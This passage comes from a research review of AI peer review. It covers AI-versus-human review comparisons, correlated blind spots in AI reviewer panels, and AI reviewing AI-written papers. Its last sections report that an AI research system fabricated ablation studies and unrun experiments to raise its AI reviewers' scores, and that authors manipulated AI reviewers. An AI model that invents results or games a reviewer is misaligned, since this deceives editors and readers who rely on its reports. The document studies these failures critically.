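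*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned Claude review to the human review in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order in which the reviews were shown. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that the editors did not know an AI had written one of the reviews.

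新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, breaks the scores down by topic. Claude averaged 8.7 out of 10 and the human reviewers 6.0. The gap was widest on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many human reviewers didn't mention, and on sources (9.55 against 4.73). Claude won all the comparisons on sources when it had web access, but only 62% of them without it.

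The tuned prompt told Claude to look for earlier work that the authors had missed. Unlike Skepthical, Claude was not limited to the papers that the authors cite, which could help with papers that span fields. A reviewer that searched this widely might find the study of forest maps and identify the same flaw in the pollution paper. But it would have to use the right search terms, and a search for satellites, pollution and hospital admissions might not find the forest study.

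King and Worthington expected readers to doubt such a one-sided result, so they tested several other explanations. These are some of the checks, as 新智元 and Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describe them:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude won by writing more | Compare only the 44 pairs of similar length | Claude won all 44 |
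| GPT-5.5 likes the way AI writes | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style | No human review won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some human reviewers were mediocre | Take the top 40% of human reviews, then the 28 pairs with the closest scores | No human review won |
| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compare its scores on old and new papers, without web access | 8.2 for papers up to 2022, 8.1 for 2025–2026 |
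| The result depends on one judge | Let Claude and GPT models swap roles, in 416 comparisons | AI won over 90% with either judge |
| GPT-5.5 had not read the papers | Give it the full manuscripts | Claude won at least 132 of 134 |

The six checks make it unlikely that length or style explains the result. But the judge in all six was a language model, and language models may rate the same kinds of criticism highly, whatever the style. The only human judgments of which review was better are the 30 made by editors.

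The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%), which 新智元 finds telling. But GPT-5.5 practically always chose the AI review, so agreeing with it just meant choosing the AI review. The 87% is the same 26 out of 30 as before, and a judge who picked the AI review every time without reading it would have agreed with the editors just as often.

### Which reviews contain more mistakes?

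A reader can prefer a review that is wrong, so King and Worthington also checked the reviews for accuracy. They split the matched Claude reviews and the human reviews into single statements and had a language model compare each statement with the manuscript. The model judged Claude's statements wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and the human reviewers' statements wrong in 152 of 956 (15.9%). It found at least one mistake in 37.1% of the Claude reviews and 64.2% of the human ones. The checking seems to have been reliable, since people agreed with 87 of the 90 verdicts they reviewed and the model caught all 258 statements that the researchers had deliberately reversed.

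Kim and colleagues found the opposite, that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. Part of the reason is that they compared AI with the best of about three human reviewers, and the worst of the three was wrong more often than any of the models. The task was also harder, because the Nature-family papers came with an average of five or six supplementary files and often a lot of code, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 had one manuscript to read.

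The two studies also counted different things as mistakes. King and Worthington counted a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example when a reviewer said that the authors had done no robustness checks but a later section described some. GPT-5.2's objection to the LHCb paper would not have counted as a mistake, because the parameters were missing. Nor would a reviewer's false claim that satellites measure pollution at street level, unless the paper contradicted it. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues could also use their own knowledge of the field to identify mistakes.

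This difference matters for a paper that spans fields, because a reviewer who misunderstands an unfamiliar subject will often describe the manuscript accurately but get facts about the subject wrong. Claude's low error rate is good evidence that it read the papers carefully, but much weaker evidence that it understood their subjects.

### Newer models or kinder judges?

Claude Opus 4.8 came out later than the models that the 45 scientists assessed, so some of its success may come from general improvement in AI models. The evidence for that is mixed. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which a language model applies the same three questions in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better on it than Opus 4.5. About 71% of its criticisms were fully positive, against 75% for the older model, and both raised nearly 40% of the best human points. GPT-5.4 was right more often than GPT-5.2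 but raised fewer of those points. The benchmark underrates models that find good points the human reviewers missed, because only matches with human criticisms count towards the share of human points raised.

The benchmark also shows that ratings can depend heavily on the judge. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the AI judge rated 88.9% that way. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 53.1% with the scientists to 75.5% with the AI judge, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%. The benchmark leaves out four of the papers and uses a slightly later version of the agent software, but neither change seems big enough to explain GPT-5.2's increase of nearly 30 points. One of the failings Kim and colleagues list is that the AI judge is lenient towards technically detailed criticisms. If GPT-5.5 is lenient in the same way, its unanimous verdict for Claude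 overstates the lead specialists would have found.

King and Worthington cite two journal studies from 2026 that seem to conflict. At BMJ Open, Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues asked two editors to rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written them. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first study compared the range of points in the reviews and the second compared how good the reviews seemed to editors. A well-written review can make a narrower range of points.

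An overall verdict can also hide differences in which flaws reviewers find. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) compared human reviewers with five AI review systems on 600 machine-learning papers. They pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers reported and used a language model to remove those it classified as invalid. Human reviewers had found 31% of the critical flaws in the pool, while two of the AI systems, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, had found 35% and 22%. The pool contained only flaws that at least one reviewer had reported, not those that everyone missed, so such low shares suggest that the reviewers mostly found different flaws.

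Among the AI systems, Reviewer2 found the most flaws, SEA-E's comments on novelty had the best support in earlier literature, and TreeReview focused too much on presentation. No system matched the human reviewers on every measure. These are specialised systems, some built on small models, so we can probably infer little about Claude Opus 4.8 from their individual scores.

### Judging a review from outside the field

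The three former editors in the Harvard study had not read the manuscripts. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) cites other commentators who say the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects either. He counts this as a flaw, though he considers the study's robustness checks thorough. For research that spans several fields, however, the editors' lack of expertise makes the experiment more realistic, because an editor handling such a paper has to judge at least some of the reviews without knowing the field. The 26 votes out of 30 suggest that this editor will find AI reviews convincing, but they don't show whether the editor should.

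People who know the paper well sometimes prefer AI reviews too. AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that authors and committee members at the conference rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. Those authors were in a better position than the editors to tell when a criticism was wrong.

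Turner separates two jobs of peer review: helping authors improve a paper and helping editors decide whether to publish it. The Harvard study tested only the first, and did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better. False criticisms do less harm when a review is meant to help authors, who can usually recognise and ignore them. Authors are less able to do this when a paper spans fields. The pollution researchers chose a random split because they didn't know it was a problem, so they might dismiss a correct criticism of it as readily as a false one.

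## Does a panel of AI reviewers have fewer blind spots than one?

A panel of AI reviewers misses fewer errors than a single reviewer, but usually far more than one would expect from its size, because its members tend to overlook the same errors.

### What three reviewers miss together

Suppose three AI reviewers each find half of the errors in a paper, and whether one finds an error is unrelated to whether the others do. The first reviewer misses half of the errors, the second misses half of those, and the third misses half of what remains, so together they miss 12.5% of the errors.

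Now suppose that no model notices 30% of the errors because they fall in a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that every member of a panel tends to miss. If each reviewer still finds half of all the errors, it must find 50 of every 70 visible ones (71%) and miss the other 29%. All three reviewers miss 0.286³, or 2.3%, of the visible errors, which is 1.6% of the total. Adding the 30% that nobody notices brings the share missed by all three to about 32%. Five more reviewers would lower that share only to 30%, whereas eight fully independent reviewers would together miss 0.4%.

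Testing the reviewers one at a time would not show whether they share the blind spot, since each finds 50% of the errors either way. Comparing their findings gives a hint, because 25% of the errors would turn up in both sets of findings if the reviewers were independent, and 36% would if they shared the blind spot. However, their agreement is only weak evidence about errors that nobody found.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses an invented conference to show how comparing reviewers' picks can help estimate how many acceptable papers they all missed. Three AI reviewers nominate papers, and human experts make the final choice. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The second reviewer therefore picked 6 of the first's 36, or one in six. If it also picked one in six of the acceptable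 papers that the first passed over, there were 180 such papers, since it picked 30 of them. All three reviewers missed the other 150. If the reviewers have similar tastes, the true number is higher.

That minimum can be much too low when the reviewers share a blind spot. If the three reviewers in the earlier example had examined 1,000 errors, the same calculation would give about 16 missed by all three. The true number would be about 316, because the method can't count errors that no model can notice. An audit can count these errors because experts check a random sample of what the panel passed over. For a paper that spans several fields, specialists from each field would read some of the passages that no AI reviewer had criticised.

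### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

Reviewers also score papers, and averaging several scores partly cancels their errors. Errors cancel less when they are *correlated*, meaning that different reviewers tend to make them on the same items. If the errors of *n* equally accurate reviewers are independent, the variance of their average (a measure of its typical error) is 1/*n* of a single reviewer's. If every pair of reviewers has errors with a correlation of *r*, the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single reviewer's, so the panel is as accurate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers.

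If the errors of eight reviewers have a pairwise correlation (*r*) of 0.3, the panel is equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers can never raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here.

Researchers have found correlations at least this high in other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts judged labels for products in online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 among 13 models that rated answers to users' questions. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about two independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were also worth about two when judging how the meanings of two sentences were related.

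### Eight models and 1,404 papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 3 December 2026) is the most direct test of AI review panels. The researchers had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The study compared them with human reviewers at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' reply, the reviewers' discussion and the decision by an area chair, the committee member who weighs the reviews.

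Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 came closest. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. This range comes from the panel's agreement with human ratings, not from the formula above, so it is a coincidence that the 2.6 in the example falls within it.

The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. All eight models' reviews combined still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. Human reviewers also miss most of each other's points. In the study of Nature-family papers, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms. At that rate, three more reviewers, if independent, would together miss 41% (0.742³) of the first one's criticisms. Eight models therefore seem to cover about as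 much as three people, though the two studies used different papers and may have counted matches differently.

When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers also asked nine AI systems to make the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews.

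Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Making the errors less correlated is easy on its own, since adding random noise to every score would do it, but that would also make the scores worse.

All of the study's measures use human judgement as the standard, not whether the papers were right. The main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. All three human reviewers recommended the arsenic life paper, so if an AI panel had given it a low score because arsenic-based DNA would fall apart in water, the study would have counted that score as an error. The study is good evidence that AI panels are less varied than they look, but it can't show how well they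 would handle a claim that the human reviewers weren't qualified to check.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Models also make the same mistakes in tests that have an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

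Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of more accurate models therefore gains less from each extra member, but it may still miss less than a panel of weaker ones because its members make fewer mistakes.

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical with models from several companies, but the evidence on how much that helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when its past errors had differed most from the first model's,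 regardless of which company made it. The study covers only six set-ups, but it suggests that an editor who wants a varied panel should compare models' mistakes on papers with known errors instead of choosing models by company.

Running one model many times removes only random variation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Each model's repeated answers scattered independently around its own average, but the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. More runs would not correct that.

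AI reviewers still differ a great deal in how they score and rank papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated 150 papers. Four gave at least a "weak accept" to 80–99% of them, while two Claude models did so for 7–17%. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair. But a strict reviewer and a lenient one can overlook the same flaw, so different scores don't rule out a shared blind spot.

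### Are some errors just hard for everyone?

Reviewers with nothing in common would still miss many of the same errors if some errors were harder to find than others. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tested whether difficulty explains shared failures, using the results of 395 models on 27,842 test questions. On a scale where 0 means that two models fail together no more often than their accuracy predicts, the typical pair scored 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for estimates of how difficult each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, the typical correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, or practically nothing. A further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small remaining correlation of 0.068.

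*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what their teammates know. Three copies of a Claude model all misread a teammate together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some situations are harder for every player, and this alone would make shared errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as frequent as independent errors would. Mixing different models removed the excess above that level, but not the shared errors caused by hard situations.

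These results make it less likely that models from different companies share many hidden defects beyond finding the same questions hard. They don't settle whether people find those questions hard too. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model failed because the same fact was missing from its training text would count as difficult, even if any atmospheric scientist could answer it. He warns that the adjusted figure does not prove independence. Wei and colleagues partly address this problem by having people and models score the same papers, and the models' errors were still more correlated than the people's. But they measured errors against human scores, so a preference common to all the models would also count as a correlated error.

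The agreement on wrong answers that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured is also harder to explain by difficulty alone. A hard question makes two models likely to be wrong together, but they would choose the same wrong answer so often only if something made it attractive. Accepting the random split in the invented pollution paper could be a similarly attractive mistake for AI reviewers, because their training text presumably includes many papers that use random splits without noting any problem.

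For an editor, it matters whether an error is hard or invisible. Suppose half of the errors in a paper are easy, so that each reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 10%. The reviewers have no blind spot and are independent on every error. These are the shares of errors that everyone on the panel would miss, alongside the two earlier examples:

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Eight reviewers |
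|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard | 50% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 30% invisible to every reviewer | 50% | 32% | 30% |
| Half easy, half hard | 50% | 36% | 22% |

Three reviewers do slightly worse with hard errors than with invisible ones. But each extra reviewer has some chance of finding a hard error, so a larger panel eventually catches it. Adding reviewers of the same kind will never catch an invisible error.

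Reviewers on a panel can also make the same mistake because they all read the same faulty text. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. Their average failure rate was about the same whether they all received the same corruption (59.9%) or different ones (59.2%). But all eight failed on 7.0% of the records when the corruption was the same, compared with 4.6% when it differed. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming this effect, so the result is only suggestive. A review panel would face the same risk if all its members worked from one faulty summary of the paper, or from a PDF conversion that had dropped a table.

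### Collecting criticisms or counting votes

An editor can combine a panel's reviews into one list of possible problems, or keep only the criticisms that several reviewers make. The two methods can give very different results when the reviewers' errors are correlated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from another field. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. But the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

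In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best single system detected 71% of the errors, and all the systems combined detected 93%. The commercial service Refine.ink found the most errors that every other system missed, though at a high cost per error. Combining the systems would have helped more if they had failed independently. Seven of them had detection rates between 30% and 71%, and with independent failures those seven alone would be expected to miss about 0.3 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together missed seven.

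The drawback is a very long list of criticisms. Those seven systems wrote 2,437 about the ten papers, or about 244 per paper, many of them presumably repeats. Voting would shorten the list, but it would also discard an objection that only one model raised. An objection that combines facts from two fields seems especially likely to be raised by only one.

Agreement among AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models judge which of two answers was better. Because their errors were correlated, a unanimous verdict gave only as much evidence as the votes of 3.5 independent judges. If eight AI reviewers all say that a paper violates some rule of atmospheric science, the editor should still check with an atmospheric scientist.

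### Human reviewers who use the same models

The same problem may be spreading to human panels, since many reviewers now write with the help of a language model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied the 75,800 reviews of papers under consideration at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of these reviews AI-generated. The researchers concluded that AI reviewers lack the diversity of human ones and called this a "hivemind" effect.

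Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how the overlap between reviews of the same paper changed over time. He used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match those that concerned the same fault in the same part of the paper. He then calculated overlap as the number of matched problems divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. Two reviewers of the same paper shared 1.1 problems on average, up from 0.6. A third review added 5.5 new problems to those in the other two, down from 6.1.

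Overlap also rose at two other machine-learning conferences and in two groups of journals, F1000 and PLOS, but by much less. At F1000 it was 5.8 points higher in 2026 than in 2019–2023.

Gusev then used a detector to flag reviews that an AI had probably written or edited. At ICLR in 2026–2027, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones. Across journals in physics, medicine, biology and geoscience, the difference was 5.4 points. Similar wording could make criticisms easier to match, so he had a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews without changing their content. This raised the overlap by less than a point.

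It is less clear how much of the sudden rise at ICLR comes from AI. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector flagged 63% of the 2027 reviews, up from 45%, but a second detector flagged about 17% in both years. The conference also changed its form to ask for "critical" weaknesses, which could have led reviewers to raise the same points. However, they listed about as many problems as before.

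For papers that span fields, this could undo some of the benefit of choosing reviewers from different disciplines. Suppose an editor finds an atmospheric scientist and a machine-learning specialist for the pollution paper, and each asks the same model to draft a review, then corrects only what looks wrong to them. The editor would receive two reports based largely on one model's list of problems.

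### Can a model play an atmospheric scientist?

To cover several disciplines with an AI panel, a designer can tell one copy of a model to review as an atmospheric scientist, another as a machine-learning specialist and a third as a public health researcher. These roles don't change what the model knows, because they are only text in the prompt and leave its parameters (the numbers that store what it learned in training) unchanged. They may still change which facts the model uses, much as asking a doctor to think about drug interactions can bring up something the doctor would have overlooked.

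Tests of expert roles on other tasks have had mixed results. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Hu and colleagues found that expert roles helped with tasks that depend on matching what users want but hurt performance on tasks that require recalling knowledge. *mimeo* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles, in which roles made answers sound more expert but less clear. Roles worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better in science and technology. *mimeo* also cites a more favourable study of nine models and 27 tasks, in which expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference.

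Giving a model a role clearly changes the reviews it writes. *PeerCheck* (2026) had three models review papers as professors, PhD students, undergraduates and industry experts. GPT-4o was most generous as an industry expert, while DeepSeek-V3 gave cautious ratings in every role. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually emphasised theory and analysis, but focused on applications as an industry expert. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that telling models to review as experts made their criticism more systematic, though not consistently more like a human's. Neither result shows that a role helps a model find more real errors.

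Several roles may work better than one. Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), found that a single role doesn't necessarily improve results, but that adding more can help if they are well designed. The 2026 paper describes a reviewing tool with a large pool of roles. Its designers gave each role a balanced brief instead of confining it to one aspect of the paper under review.

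That choice could matter for claims that require combined knowledge to check. With the invented numbers used earlier (a 95% chance of recalling the machine-learning fact, a 70% chance of recalling the atmospheric one and a 50% chance of connecting them), one reviewer would catch the random split 33% of the time. Two reviewers, if independent, would catch it 55% of the time.

Now suppose roles make each reviewer better at recalling its own field's fact (99% for the machine-learning specialist and 90% for the atmospheric scientist), but each recalls the other field's fact only half the time. The pair would now catch the random split only 42% of the time, though they would catch an error that required only the atmospheric fact 95% of the time instead of 91%. If roles do narrow a model's attention in this way, they would help reviewers catch errors in uncovered claims but make errors in combined-knowledge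 claims harder to catch. The two reviewers could make up for this by exchanging facts, but the teams in the hidden-profile experiment rarely asked each other what they knew.

Giving AI reviewers different reading material may add more variety than giving them different roles, since the material can supply facts that the model doesn't recall. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that search for related work before reviewing. On its developers' measure of how much reviews of the same paper differ, the system scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for the other AI systems they tested. They suspect its reviews vary more than those of other AI systems because each run explores slightly different literature. For the pollution paper, the reviewer playing the atmospheric scientist could read a textbook chapter on satellite measurements.

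None of these studies gave models the roles of specialists in different fields and then counted how many planted errors they found. A fair test would compare such a panel with the same model run as many times without roles, because extra runs alone will usually find more errors. It would also limit both groups to the same number of criticisms. Otherwise, the roles might seem to help only because they led the models to write more.

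## What happens when AI also wrote the research?

AI reviewers are probably less likely to catch an error when AI also wrote the paper. The reviewer may rely on the same false assumption that led to the error. It may also rate the paper too highly because it favors the way AI writes. And if the author is an AI system that revises its paper until an AI reviewer approves it, most of the errors left will be ones the reviewer can't detect.

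If an AI system had carried out the invented pollution study, it might have chosen a random split because it had learned from papers that used them. An AI reviewer might accept the split for the same reason. A reviewer that preferred AI's writing style could still see the split, but it might score the paper above a more plainly written study that used the right test. Revision would fix the problems the reviewer raised, such as missing error bars, but leave the inflated accuracy in place.

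### When author and reviewer share a false belief

A reviewer's detection rate on human errors may be a poor predictor of how well it catches errors made by a similar model. Suppose choosing the right test in each of 100 studies requires knowing some fact, and a model always recalls that fact for 33 of the studies and never for the other 67. If people write all 100 papers and always choose the wrong test, the model catches 33 errors. If the model writes the papers, it chooses the right test in those 33 and the wrong one in the other 67. It then catches none of the 67 errors when it reviews the papers, so its detection rate falls from 33% to zero even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

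Real models are less consistent. If recall were purely random each time, the model would catch a third of its own errors, the same share it catches of other authors' errors. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, but none of the studies described here measured it.

AI authors do make errors like the random split. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them, writes papers about them and reviews the results. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Random sampling had caused about 57% of that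 paper's test set to overlap with its training set. The reviewers may have missed the overlap, or they may have noticed it and still given the paper passing scores.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a mistake that an AI system made because it didn't know a field norm. The system was trying to improve a method for distinguishing images of familiar types of object from images of unfamiliar types. Programs in this field normally process the two groups in separate batches. The system's code adjusted the method's results using statistics from each batch. Since every image in a batch came from the same group, those statistics carried information about the answer, and the method appeared to work better than it did.

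The researchers say a human expert would spot this problem immediately, but the system often arrived at such solutions. They expect the problem to persist even as coding agents improve. An AI reviewer reading only the paper would see an ordinary-sounding adjustment, and could object only if it knew the convention the author didn't.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. Another DeepSeek model then played the reviewers. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%, with the rest tied. The simulated reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

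None of the AI-written papers reported real results. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the researchers had the author model predict the results instead. The AI reviewers accepted 78 such papers.

Human annotators did not share the AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers. The researchers gave them the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the biggest lead. The annotators chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. These percentages match 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements. That is too few judgements to show that the human-written papers were better, but enough to cast doubt on the AI reviewers' large preference.

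Style seems to explain part of AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers. When a language model rephrased 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the papers DeepSeek had written, so the preference seems to be for AI writing in general rather than for a model's own work.

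The AI reviewers also tended to give human-written papers lower scores when their abstracts contained more negative words, which are common in papers on bias or risk. This could penalise researchers for being honest about a method's limits. If the pollution paper had used the right test, it would have had to report lower accuracy and warn readers against using the model in other regions, and it might have scored worse than the flawed version.

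A much larger study, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), found little sign of favouritism in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from real conferences. At ICLR, reviewers who had used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the extra 0.38-point increase for AI-assisted papers shrank to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

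Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent favouritism to leniency. AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers generous scores whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones (6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest-rated). If a reviewer adds half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, the group with a larger share of weak papers gets a larger average increase, even if the reviewer can't tell which papers are AI-assisted.

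Leniency can't fully explain the result from *LLM-REVal*, though, because it can narrow the gap between a weak paper and a good one but can't put the weak one ahead. The studies also looked at different kinds of papers. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as AI-assisted if their detector estimated that AI had produced more than 15% of its text, and people had presumably done most of the research. So leniency towards weak papers is well supported, while a special preference for papers written entirely by AI is plausible but has much less evidence.

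### AI as both author and reviewer

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues first tested it on human-written ICLR papers, including some from 2025 that o4-mini could not have seen in training. On the 2025 papers, its decisions were 66% accurate, giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight. Two human committees that reviewed the same papers at another conference agreed with each other to the same degree.

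The Automated Reviewer and the human committees had matching totals but tended to err in opposite directions. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For the human committees, these figures were 17% and 52%. A reviewer that accepts half of the rejected papers is poorly suited to checking a system that can produce weak papers cheaply.

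The team then used the Automated Reviewer to grade The AI Scientist's own papers, and found that papers written by newer models scored higher. The research may well have improved, but newer models may also be better at writing in ways that o4-mini scores highly. Testing the reviewer on human-written papers can't show that it judges AI-written ones equally well. People were less impressed. The workshop would have accepted only one of the three submissions, although it accepted 70% of papers overall, and the team thought that none was good enough for the main conference.

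Agents4Science, held in October 2025, was the first conference with AI as both main author and main reviewer. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.

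| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, so the choice of model made a great difference. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. Still, the process as a whole did not favour the papers with the most AI involvement. In 23.3% of submissions, authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. The share among accepted papers was only 14.9%. Human experts influenced the final choice, so this lower share can't be attributed to the AI reviewers alone.

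The AI reviewers also caught real faults. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match the rest of the paper, and one reviewer found that an R² given as 0.0148 in the text appeared as 0.005 in a table. A careful reader could find such contradictions without specialist knowledge.

Many of the submissions applied machine learning to other sciences, as the pollution paper does. Bianchi and colleagues did not report whether the reviewers caught errors that required knowledge of both fields, and no human expert reviewed the papers that scored below 4. All the papers and reviews are public, so specialists could still check.

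*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. The conference caught attempts to do this in two papers.

### Revising until the reviewer is satisfied

Jr. AI Scientist takes an existing paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the results. It then revises its draft in response to comments from AI reviewers. Sometimes a reviewer complained that the draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove part of a method to see what that part contributes. The system often responded by fabricating the studies, and the draft's score went up.

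In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, researchers told an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers not to invent data. The instruction helped only when they also gave the system fuller records of its experiments, and even then its finished papers described some minor experiments it had never run. The AI reviewers could not have detected this because they saw the paper but not the code or results. In one set of drafts, the papers that scored higher (6.25 and 6.5) contained more invented numbers and claims than one that scored 6.

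In *LLM-REVal*, papers that fell short of the threshold went back for revision. After one round, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written papers. After two rounds, the AI reviewers had accepted every AI-written paper. Some of the improvement was real, since human annotators judged that revision had improved the AI-written papers on 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewording could address. But another 56 criticisms needed more than rewording, and the results in the accepted AI-written papers were still predictions.

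Even honest revision can mislead an editor. Suppose a draft has ten errors and the AI reviewer can detect six of them. If the author corrects those six, the paper is much better, but the same reviewer will find nothing wrong with it even though four errors remain. The reviewer's detection rate on those four is zero, so an editor who assumes it still finds its usual 60% of errors might wrongly conclude that few or none are left.

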